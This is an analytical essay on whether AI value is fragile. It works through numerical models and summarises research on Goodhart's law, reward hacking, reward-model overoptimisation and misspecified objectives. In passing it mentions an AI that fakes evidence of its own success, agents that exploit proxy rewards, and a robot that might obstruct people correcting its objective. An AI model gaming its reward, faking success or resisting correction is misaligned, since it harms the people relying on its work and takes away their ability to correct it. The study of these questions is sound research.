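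Turner asked whether one could describe the relevant perturbations without describing the process that produces them. Wentworth answered that one only needs to know which perturbations occur, not where they come from. Turner then explained that he had been using the words differently. He would pick one thing to vary, such as an agent's utility function, and count everything else as dynamics. Replacing a maximiser with a more cautious agent would change the dynamics, and so would changing the society around the agent. He admitted that this division might not be clean.

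Wentworth's formula leaves out at least one kind of dynamics because it assumes that the agent always picks the outcome with the highest score. A quantiliser, one of the cautious agents that Turner mentioned, picks at random from a top fraction of its options. In the earlier example with the numbers from 0 to 1,000, a quantiliser did far better than a maximiser. A rule based only on goals and reachable outcomes would treat the two agents alike.

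It is also unclear what to vary when an AI learns its goal. Turner noted that altering the finished goal is a different perturbation from removing one per cent of the training data and seeing what goal results. The second makes the learning process part of the dynamics, and that process might turn a small gap in the data into a large error or fill the gap correctly. Grace's argument from faces is about the second kind of perturbation, while the 2ε bound is about the first.

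Meanwhile, researchers on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to collect reward, had been looking for a good way to measure the distance between two goals. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the obvious measure, the square root of the summed squared differences between the rewards, is misleading. Multiplying every reward by a thousand gives a large distance without changing the agent's preferences, while reversing the signs of tiny rewards gives a small distance but reverses every preference. The 2ε bound still holds in the second case because the loss is tiny in absolute terms, but it may be the largest loss possible. An error is usefully small only if it is small compared with the difference between good and bad outcomes.

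*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a measure of the distance between reward functions that ignores changes of scale. It also ignores some bonuses that cancel out over time, such as a reward for entering a room that is offset by a penalty for leaving it. The paper proves a limit on how much value an agent can lose by pursuing one reward function instead of another, and this limit shrinks to zero as the EPIC distance does. EPIC does not depend on how the environment responds to actions, so it resembles what Wentworth was hoping for.

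Skalse and colleagues argue that a measure should depend on the environment. Suppose an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability. A reward of 10 for heads and nothing for tails is then worth the same on average as a reward of 5 for either, and an agent will act identically under both. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the first reward is worth 9 on average and the second is still worth 5, so the agent may act differently. Whether the two reward functions are equivalent therefore depends on the coin's probabilities, which are part of the environment.

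Their own measures, called STARC, first remove every difference that cannot affect the agent's preferences in a given environment, and then compare what is left. The STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst possible loss, so a small distance guarantees a small loss and a large distance means a large loss is possible. They prove that any other measure that gives both limits must agree with theirs up to constant factors. They also show that EPIC gives neither limit under their definition of loss, which covers agents that pursue the wrong reward imperfectly as well as those that maximise it. For this kind of agent, a measure that gives both limits must therefore take some account of the environment, which supports Turner's side of the exchange.

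A model can still keep an agent's error separate from its power. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a test that the agent's values must pass, which determines how far they may differ from human values. A separate rule, called an optimiser, turns the agent's values into probabilities for each outcome and has a parameter for how powerful the agent is. At zero the agent changes nothing, and as the parameter rises, the outcomes the agent scores highly become more likely. The paper calls a set of values catastrophic only if it leads to the worst result under every such optimiser as the parameter goes to infinity. This definition accounts for many differences between powerful agents, but it leaves out any agent that stops short of maximising and any society that can still reduce the agent's power.

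## Worked cases in which one claim holds and another fails

We can use Turner's definition to check whether any of the four claims implies another by fixing the dynamics, choosing a perturbation and calculating the loss. A single consistent case in which one claim is true and another false shows that the first does not imply the second. The models below are invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short, and are not estimates of how the future will go.

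In the allocation models, one agent controls all the resources, which total one unit. It divides them among several goods exactly according to its goal, and nobody can correct it.

### A thousand goods

Suppose there are 1,000 goods, each of which needs its own long definition, and no rule generates the list. Any full description of these values is very long, so complexity of value is true. Total value is the sum of each good's contribution, which is the square root of its share of the resources. Returns therefore diminish, since a good that gets four times the resources contributes only twice as much.

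The best division gives every good 1/1,000 of the resources, for a total of 1,000 × √(1/1,000) = √1,000, or about 31.6. An agent that ignores 50 of the goods and values the other 950 correctly gives each of those 1/950, for a total of √950, or about 30.8. This is √(950/1,000) = √0.95, or about 97.5%, of the maximum. The agent leaves out 5% of the goods but loses only about 2.5% of the value, because the resources those goods would have received go to the others.

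This robustness comes from adding the goods together, not from the square root. With any other power between 0 and 1, the agent would keep between 95% and 100%. Larger omissions do more harm, though the loss is still gradual. An agent ignoring half of the goods would keep 71%, and one ignoring 900 of them would keep 32%.

If value is instead the product of the 1,000 shares, the agent achieves 0%, and would have done so even if it had left out only one good. The two descriptions of value list the same goods and differ only in whether they say to add the square roots of the shares or to multiply the shares. Values can therefore be equally complex but differ greatly in fragility.

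The additive model can also be fragile to the omission of one particular good. Suppose one of 1,000 goods has a weight of 100 and the other 999 each have a weight of 1, with each weight multiplying the square root of that good's share. The maximum is then √(100² + 999), or about 104.9. An agent that leaves out only the heavy good gets √999, about 30% of the maximum, while an agent that leaves out only one light good loses less than 0.01%.

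The same model contains a Goodhart failure that does little harm. Suppose the agent's proxy is the sum over its 950 goods, and the agent starts from the ideal division. As it moves resources away from the other 50, the proxy rises from 30.0 to 30.8 and true value falls from 31.6 to 30.8. The proxy and true value move in opposite directions throughout, but the total loss of true value is only 2.5%. Under the product rule, a similar move would reduce true value to zero.

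### Two goods

A value can have a very short description and still be fragile. Suppose value is √(ab), where a and b are the shares of resources that go to two easily defined goods, such as diamond and gold, and a + b = 1. An even split is best and gives a value of 0.5. An agent whose goal leaves out b puts everything into a and gets √(1 × 0) = 0.

Changing the weights is much less harmful. An agent that maximises a^0.6 × b^0.4 will divide the resources 60 to 40. This gives √0.24, or about 0.49, which keeps 98% of the value.

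| Division between a and b | Share of the maximum value |
| --- | --- |
| 50 to 50 | 100% |
| 60 to 40 | 98% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% |
| 95 to 5 | 44% |
| 99 to 1 | 20% |
| 100 to 0 | 0% |

These intuitions about weights are harder to formalise for real values. *Very different very adequate outcomes*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, imagines an AI that maximises a weighted mixture of a person's pleasure and the satisfaction of their preferences. Its author argues that any weight on preferences from 5% to 95% would lead to an acceptable future, though the futures would differ enormously, and that only weights near 0% or 100% risk disaster. A commenter asked why 5% isn't already close enough to zero to be a disaster. If a shift to 5% halved the value of the future by the correct standard, it would be as bad as a 50% risk of losing everything. The author conceded that the argument was "handwavy",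 and replied that what matters is for every preference to have some real influence on the future.

The table supports both of them to some extent. An agent that gives b only 5% avoids total ruin but loses more than half of the value, so the commenter was right to ask what counts as acceptable. The rows in between are also a reason to be careful about describing futures as either wonderful or worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against assuming that likely futures divide this way, and even a value as fragile as √(ab) can take any level between the two extremes.

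An agent can also get the weights nearly right but combine them by the wrong rule. Suppose it maximises 0.51a + 0.49b. Each unit of a scores slightly more than each unit of b, so the agent puts everything into a and real value falls to zero. If it had used the same weights as powers, it would have divided the resources 51 to 49 and kept 99.98% of the real value. The 2ε bound still holds, because the agent scores the all-diamond outcome at 0.51 when its real value is 0, an error larger than the entire range of real value, which runs from 0 to 0.5.

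These percentages depend on how one measures value. An agent that maximised ab would make the same choices as one that maximised √(ab), at least when outcomes are certain, but a 95 to 5 division keeps 44% of the value under √(ab) and only 19% under ab. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, set the scale using gambles. They count the best future as more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the other future for certain. On this approach, someone who says that a 95 to 5 division keeps 44% of the value would value that division the same as a 44% chance of the ideal one, with nothing otherwise. Two people can therefore rank every future in the same order and still disagree about how fragile value is, because they have different attitudes to risk.

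How much the agent controls and how others respond can matter as much as the rule. Suppose the agent that ignores b controls only 90% of the resources, and other people spend the remaining 10% on b. The division is then 90 to 10, which keeps 60% of the value. If the others control half of the resources, they can restore the ideal division and no value is lost, even though the agent's motives are just as defective.

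### The sign flip

A simple value can also be fragile. If an AI is meant to make as much diamond as possible, the tiny edit of adding a minus sign to its utility function reverses every preference, and the AI would destroy diamonds instead. This kind of fragility does not depend on the value being complex.

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Hyperexistential separation* that an AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death, meaning an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that contains an exact statement of human values V fails this test unless its builders are sure they know how to make it pursue V, because a very small change to the design could make it maximise −V instead. A less accurate goal might therefore be safer, even though it would do less good if everything worked.

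How bad a sign flip is depends on whether value can fall below zero. With √(ab), the worst outcome is worth 0, so the flipped agent does no more harm than the agent that forgot about gold. If the standard counts suffering as negative, the flipped agent has a reason to create as much suffering as it can. Suppose the value of futures ranges from −100 to 100. An agent that ignored human values might leave an empty universe worth 0, while the flipped agent would aim for −100.

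The flip is a tiny change to the text but one of the largest possible changes to the scores, since the agent misjudges the best future by 200 points. It is also unusually easy to notice. An AI whose values leave out consciousness may behave well in every ordinary situation, but one with reversed preferences will do the wrong thing in even the easiest cases. A coding bug once flipped the sign of the reward while OpenAI was training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, and the harm was limited to offensive text. The same bug could do much more harm in an agent that nobody could switch off.

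### Worlds with and without orthogonality

In a world where every agent above a certain level of intelligence comes to want exactly √(ab), whatever it wanted before, orthogonality is false, because no agent above that level can want only diamonds. But value is still just as fragile. Superintelligent agents would pose little danger, but a less intelligent agent could still want only diamonds, and with a large enough army it could take control of all the resources and leave nothing of value.

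They might also have an excellent future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, warns against assuming that people will miss a target just because it is small. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The intelligent agents in the imagined world likewise aim for the right division of resources, so the fragility of value does them no harm as long as they stay in charge.

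In a world where any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and value follows the additive model with 1,000 goods, orthogonality and complexity are both true. A brilliant paperclip maximiser would achieve nothing of value if it took over, but an agent that cares about 950 of the goods would achieve 97.5% of the possible value. Engineers in this world would need to give their AI roughly the right goals, but they could make quite a few mistakes in the details without losing much value.

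### Goodhart's law without ruin, and ruin without Goodhart's law

Suppose an alien species evolves with nearly all human values but hardly feels boredom. It spreads across many galaxies and fills them with endless repetitions of its favourite game. If repetition adds no value, this future is nearly worthless to us, like the one created by Yudkowsky's mind without boredom.

Changing one human motive has led to an enormous loss here, but Goodhart's law does not apply because no measure has failed. Nobody chose the aliens as a proxy for humanity or selected them because their values had seemed to agree with ours, and the aliens know what they want and get it.

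In the opposite case, a hospital hires the surgeon with the highest mark in an exam. The mark is the sum of ability and luck, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and the winner scores six points above average. As in the earlier calculation with noise, about half of those six points will be luck, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure. The mark therefore overstates the new surgeon's ability, but the hospital has still hired an extremely good surgeon, about three standard deviations above average.

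*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why high totals in cases like this do not come almost entirely from luck. In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare so quickly that fewer than 1% of results at least four standard deviations above average are also at least five above. A high total is therefore much more likely to come from fairly large amounts of both ability and luck than almost entirely from either one. In the surgeon's case, three points of ability and three of luck are about 8,000 times as likely as six points of luck and none of ability.

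| Case | What holds | What fails or does not apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 goods, square roots added, 50 goods ignored | Complexity; Goodhart's law | Value fragility: 97.5% remains |
| 1,000 goods, shares multiplied, 50 goods ignored | Complexity; value fragility | Robustness: 0% remains |
| Two simple goods, √(ab), one dropped | Value fragility | Complexity |
| Two simple goods, √(ab), weighted 60 to 40 | Robustness: 98% remains | Complexity; value fragility to this change |
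| A simple value with its sign reversed | Value fragility | Complexity |
| All highly intelligent agents want √(ab) | Value fragility | Orthogonality |
| Any goal is possible, and 1,000 goods add up | Orthogonality; complexity | Value fragility to small omissions |
| Aliens who hardly feel boredom | Value fragility | Goodhart's law: there is no proxy |
| A surgeon chosen by a noisy exam | Goodhart's law, in its regressional form | Ruin: the choice is still very good |

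### Which models resemble real values

The most important feature of the allocation models is whether more of one good can make up for the lack of another. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that multiplying the values of different goods is often more accurate than adding them. A future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacked diversity, and so could a future of very diverse drones engineered to be happy. They also argue that severe depression may leave someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money much closer to an average life than to the best lives people have.

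In one simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and even a future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034. One future in a thousand reaches about 0.48. Most futures in the model are therefore poor, even though each factor averages 0.5.

That result is about futures whose factors are set at random, so it has little bearing on an agent whose values are nearly right. If such an agent gets every factor to 0.9, a future with five factors is worth 0.9⁵, or 59% of the maximum, but one with twenty is worth only 12%. Here a longer list makes value more fragile, the opposite of what happens when goods add up. Complexity can strengthen the case for fragility, but only given separate arguments that goods multiply and that small errors will affect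 most of them.

The example of depression does not support pure multiplication, which would make a life missing one good worth nothing. A rule under which each serious lack halves the value of everything else would fit better. One lack would leave 50% of the value, and five would leave about 3%. Real values probably mix several rules. If consciousness multiplied the sum of 1,000 other goods, an agent could forget 50 of those goods and keep 97.5% of the value, but it would lose everything if it forgot consciousness. The dispute is then about how many goods are like consciousness and how likely an AI is to miss one.

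The square roots assume diminishing returns, which may not hold. On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call linear views, twice as many resources can produce twice as much value, and the best future puts nearly everything into the most valuable use. They expect that use to be far better than almost any other. As evidence, they cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the best use of a galaxy is worth 100 and an agent with slightly wrong values picks one worth 1, it loses 99% of the value. This is a serious possibility, but a large gap between the best use and a typical one doesn't show that an agent with nearly human values would pick a typical one, since it might pick the second best, which could be worth 98.

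How bad things are counted also matters a great deal. Suppose value has an upper limit, so that x good star systems are worth x/(1 + x). One is worth 0.5, and a million are worth almost 1. Now suppose an agent fills a million systems and neglects one more, which becomes as bad as each of the others is good. If people subtract bad systems from good ones before applying the formula, the loss is negligible. If they apply the formula to the good and bad systems separately and then subtract, the one bad system takes away 0.5, about half of the total value.

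Moorhouse and MacAskill find the separate method more natural and conclude that, on most plausible views, a near-best future is a small target. Their main objection to the joint method is that when vast amounts of good and bad almost balance, one extra happy star system can turn a future no better than extinction into a near-best one. That is strange, but so is the separate method's implication that one bad system in a million can cancel half the value of all the rest. Anyone more troubled by the second result has a reason to think that value is robust to small amounts of neglect.

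## 2020 to 2026: theorems and experiments on slightly wrong objectives

The models with two goods and with a thousand show what can happen for particular numbers. From 2020, researchers proved more general results about agents with imperfect objectives, and others ran experiments that optimised language models against imperfect rewards. Most of this work is about Goodhart's law, and some of it also bears on value fragility. "Failure" means something different in almost every paper, and several of the failures are mild.

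### Leaving out an attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who wants several things and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person is better off whenever any attribute of the world rises, but limited resources keep the attributes from all rising together. The robot gradually increases its objective as far as it can, and nobody stops it.

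Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers want the highest total of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. Because diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the system maximises only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, somewhat below where it started, when revenue and engagement are just above 7 and the other two are at zero.

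The general theorem allows for much greater harm. Under two conditions, optimizing any objective that leaves out an attribute will eventually push the person's welfare below any given level. The first condition is roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable. This can hold when each additional unit of an attribute matters less than the last. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

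Much depends on this second condition. Suppose the person's utility from two attributes, x and y, is (1 − e^−x) + (1 − e^−y), and x + y cannot exceed 2. The best state is x = y = 1, with a utility of 1.26. A robot that maximizes only x will push y as low as possible.

| Lowest possible y | Final x | Person's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.77 |
| −3 | 5 | −18.1 |
| −5 | 7 | −146.4 |

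The robot's objective is the same in every row. If y cannot fall below zero, the person keeps 68% of the best possible utility. The theorem is therefore compatible with the earlier model, in which a good's share of resources can't be negative and an agent that ignored 50 of 1,000 goods kept 97.5% of the value. Some real goods also seem to have a lower limit. It is hard to see how a world could contain less than no music, for example, whereas suffering can keep growing.

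For goods without a floor, the theorem is good support for value fragility when the objective is wrong because it omits an attribute and one agent optimises it without limit. The theorem does not rely on complexity, because two attributes are enough. It doesn't cover an agent that cares about every attribute but gets the weights slightly wrong.

The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose mostly change the dynamics. The robot could hold every unmentioned attribute where it is, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. They accept that this would be difficult when these attributes are numerous and unknown. The person could instead give the robot a new objective at regular intervals, or switch it off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain on its objective, and the person would have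 to switch it off at once.

Regular updates to the objective work if the robot wastes nothing. The person names the attributes that would currently benefit them most and changes the list as the world changes. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to name at the start, and the designers don't have to intervene until the total reaches 20. If the robot leaves unmentioned attributes alone, regular updates lead all the way to the best state. These results assume that the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't obstruct them when they try to change its objective.

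### Proxies that can mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that never reverse the true ranking of two behaviors. They call two reward functions hackable if such a reversal is possible between them. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is really worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, but one that rewards only the attic is, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

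Almost no proxy is unhackable if the robot can also act at random. The proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic and the bedroom would rank a 10% chance of cleaning the attic above a certainty of cleaning the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all such policies are available, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them values all policies equally.

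This standard is very strict and ignores how much harm a wrong ranking does. Suppose a proxy gives 1.001 for the attic and 1 for each of the other rooms. It is hackable, because it slightly overrates some plans that include the attic, but a robot that maximises it will clean the whole house. The theorem is evidence that almost any imperfect proxy can rank some plans in the wrong order, which supports a weak form of Goodhart's law, but it is hardly evidence for value fragility. Skalse and colleagues describe their definitions as conservative and suggest that later work should examine when a hackable proxy is still safe to optimise to a limited extent.

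Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a more practical test. They count a policy as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy has made its true reward lower than that of the policy people started with. In one of their examples, the starting policy is typical human driving. By this test, the recommender that went from 16 to 14.1 was reward hacking, but the robot with a slight preference for attics was not.

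### Heavy and light tails

A noisy proxy's usefulness can depend more on how often it makes enormous errors than on how large its errors usually are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The score U is the true value V plus an error X.

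An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. In the table, V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is independent of V. In one column, the error is also normal with variance 1. In the other, the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³, so its variance is slightly smaller. The agent picks at random from all options whose score is above a threshold.

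| Score threshold | Average V with normal errors | Average V with heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, an option that scores 100 almost certainly has an ordinary V and an error of about 100. Kwa and colleagues prove that both patterns are general. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, the average V of the options above the threshold returns to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V of the options above the threshold grows without limit.

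They call the first pattern "catastrophic Goodhart", but V falls only as far as its starting average. If the options are answers from a decent chatbot, extreme selection produces an ordinary answer with a very high score. If the options were all possible arrangements of matter, as in the repaired version of Goodhart's law, the average would be almost worthless.

Developers usually try to prevent overoptimisation by penalising the chatbot for moving away from the model it started as. They measure the distance with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one in a billion of the original model's answers scores above 1,000. A chatbot that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 or more,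 at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If one answer in a billion billion scores above a million, giving such answers once in 100,000 times raises the average by at least as much, at a divergence of about 0.0003. In both cases the chatbot behaves as before nearly all the time, so the average V hardly changes.

Such policies exist, but training need not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise the score and the divergence together, which might also raise V. They add that a bounded reward would prevent the problem, though clipping rewards can distort a goal. For instance, a trading program with clipped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

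El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked when further selection becomes counterproductive. In several of their cases, the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, selection raises the goal to a plateau, which is close to 1 when the errors are small. If the errors follow a power law, like the heavy-tailed errors in the table, the goal rises and then falls back to where it would have been without selection, so the harm is again the loss of earlier gains.

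They draw a rough rule from the power-law case. With a correlation of 0.9 between the measure and the goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be about 0.99995. A high correlation is therefore not proof that a proxy is safe, but these figures apply only when the errors have such thick tails. With normal errors, one can select far more narrowly. When the goal and the errors both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the very top, because the highest scores come from options that really are exceptional.

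All these cases assume that errors are independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and found that thicker tails are not always worse. In one of their examples, the goal averages 1 and cannot fall below zero, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for scores above 100 lowers the average goal to about 0.0001 for one power-law error and about 0.000001 for another with a thinner tail. Because of the link between large errors and bad options, selection drives the goal towards its minimum, which is much worse than a return to the average. Knowing how often large errors occur is therefore not enough to predict the harm.

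### Small on average and small everywhere

An agent whose scores are never wrong by more than ε loses at most 2ε of value. People who train reward models usually can't check every possible answer, so they measure the average error on a sample. Two reward models with the same average error can have very different consequences.

Suppose 1,000 answers are each worth between 0 and 1, and the best is worth 0.99. One reward model scores every answer wrong by 0.001. An AI that picks the answer this model scores highest loses at most 0.002. A second model scores 999 answers correctly but gives a perfect score to the remaining one, which is worthless. Its average error is also 0.001, but an AI that searches all the answers for the highest score will choose the worthless one and lose 0.99.

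An average weights each answer by how often it occurs in the sample, while an optimiser picks the highest-scoring answer however rare it is. If an answer makes up a fraction p of the sample, an average error of δ allows an error of up to δ/p on that answer. With only 100 possible answers, all equally common, an average error of 0.0001 would guarantee that none was off by more than 0.01, so the 2ε bound would apply with ε = 0.01. But language models produce sequences of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible sequences in their experiments at more than 10^2000. No realistic sample covers more than a minute fraction of them.

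A low average error does give some protection against a weak search. Suppose an AI draws N answers at random from the same distribution as the sample and gives the one with the highest score. No answer can appear more than N times as often as it did in the sample, so the average true value can fall at most (N + 1)ε below that of an ordinary answer. With an average error of 0.001, picking the best of ten can lower average true value by no more than 0.011. For the best of a thousand, the limit is about 1, the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing, while the 2ε bound still holds.

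It isn't enough for the errors to cancel out, either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normally distributed with a variance of one. The error has a variance of four where V is between −1 and 1, and is zero everywhere else. At every level of V the errors average zero, and very large ones are rare. But about one option in 800 scores above 6 because of an error, while only one in a billion has a V above 6. However high the agent sets its threshold, nearly everything that passes has a V between −1 and 1. (They state that the average V of the selected options tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, but their point stands, because it can't go any higher.)

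El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the result can be far worse than this. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal, but the errors on bad options include rarer and larger overestimates than those on good ones. As the agent selects more strongly for the measure, the expected value of the goal goes to minus infinity. Of these theorems, this one comes closest to showing that a small error can cause unlimited harm. It requires a goal whose value can be indefinitely low and errors whose tails are thickest where outcomes are worst. An AI that could fake the evidence of its own success might meet the second requirement if faking it coincided with terrible outcomes, but the theorem gives no reason to think that most slightly wrong goals would.

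They also simulated a recommender that changes its users' tastes. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations affect what users want. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' actual satisfaction, but the version it ranked first scored 986 for satisfaction, less than 2% of the best version's 56,539. This is a severe Goodhart failure, but the formula for satisfaction was correct and the error was a wrong number in the description of how users respond. The simulation therefore gives little evidence about fragility to a change in motives. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems.

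*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a better example of a small change in motives. An agent receives a large reward, M, for reaching its real goal, then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. A second state is useful for reaching the goal but has no value in itself. The proxy reward also gives the agent M/20 for every step in this second state. If each attempt at the real goal takes 1,000 steps, pursuing it earns M/1,000 per step on average, while waiting in the useful state earns fifty times as much, so the agent waits there forever and never reaches the goal again.

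This agent's objective includes all of the true reward, and the extra reward is only 5% as large as the reward for a single success. Adding this small value to a mere means destroys all the true reward, which supports value fragility. The extra reward, M/20, is small compared with one success, but it is fifty times the best true reward per step. The 2ε bound allows a loss of M/10 per step here, far more than the agent could lose. An AI that slightly valued money for its own sake could make the same mistake if its objective rewarded keeping the money more than spending it on its intended purpose.

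### Experiments with a stand-in for people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known experiments on overoptimisation, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimised answers against the proxies using both reinforcement learning and the simpler method of picking the best of n answers. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, then fell with further optimisation.

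For reinforcement learning, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes the gold score with the formula d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data. Under this formula, the score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, then falls below that level. The experiments are direct evidence of a Goodhart effect in language models, and they measure one part of its dynamics, how the harm depends on the amount of optimisation.

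Later work mostly confirmed the pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a chatbot directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers, and this win rate also fell with too much optimisation. The same formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the results do not favour either one. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

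The tails of reward models did not explain the decline. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of random or generated texts with two open reward models, and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. Light tails should have prevented overoptimisation if the errors were also independent of true value. They suggest that the errors are not independent, perhaps because the features that inflate a proxy's score are often ones people dislike. They do not rule out heavier tails in the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

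In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added something that the original experiments had not clearly settled, which is how the gains depend on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, possible answers have independent, normally distributed values with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so an AI can do no better on average than picking the best answer it has information about. The largest of many normal values grows very slowly with their number. This gives a ceiling on the average gain of

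**σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})**

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data's limit on the gain from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Beyond a certain point, allowing more divergence without more data gains nothing.

The theory explains why gains level off, but not why they turn into losses. Its ideal proxy is the best estimate that the data allow, and optimising that estimate harder does not reduce expected true value. Expected true value falls only if the proxy has errors that were not taken into account, as people's proxies normally do.

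To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score that the proxy reached as they widened the search to as many as 8,192 answers. With noiseless labels, the predicted curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. But for the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M rather than its square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiment is good evidence that adding data brings steadily smaller improvements, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

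The "true" value in these experiments is the score that a larger model gives to a piece of text, or GPT-4's choice between two texts, so none of them measures the value of a future. Even if people had done the scoring, they would have been judging answers to questions. A fall in the gold score may mean only that the answers have become longer or less helpful. The scale also has no point that corresponds to extinction or to the best possible future, so a fall in the score doesn't translate into a percentage of value lost. The dynamics are also unlike those in Yudkowsky's stories. The chatbot controls nothing and chooses among a few thousand answers that a similar model wrote. The researchers can stop at the peak because they can see the gold score, but nobody would have such a score for human values while a powerful AI reshapes the world.

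### How much a designer would have to say

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about human preferences an AI's objective would need to contain to prevent the kind of disaster that the experiments leave out. They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the value of a world in which the AI acts without any knowledge of its surroundings or of what people want. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would fall over and lie there, and the rest of the world would carry on. The second is the value of a world in which a very capable AI maximises an objective unrelated to human preferences. They expect this value to be much lower, because the AI would rearrange everything. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two baselines, so a catastrophe need not be close to the worst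 possible outcome.

One paper proves that under certain conditions, nearly any fixed objective about outcomes leads a sufficiently capable AI to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount produces good results. This supports value fragility for one kind of dynamics, as well as the view that dynamics matter a great deal.

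The amount of information a designer supplies limits the chance of a good result. A designer who sends a message of k bits chooses among 2^k possible messages, so the message can multiply that chance by at most 2^k. If maximising an unrelated objective turns out well only one time in 2^1000, a 900-bit message raises the chance to at most one in 2^100.

This comes closer than any earlier argument to deriving fragility from complexity, and Marklund and colleagues start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to write down exactly. But the number of bits needed to avoid catastrophe depends on how rarely an AI's objective leads to a good result, which is different from the length of a full description of human values. If one objective in a million led to a good result, 20 bits could be enough, even if the full description took a billion bits.

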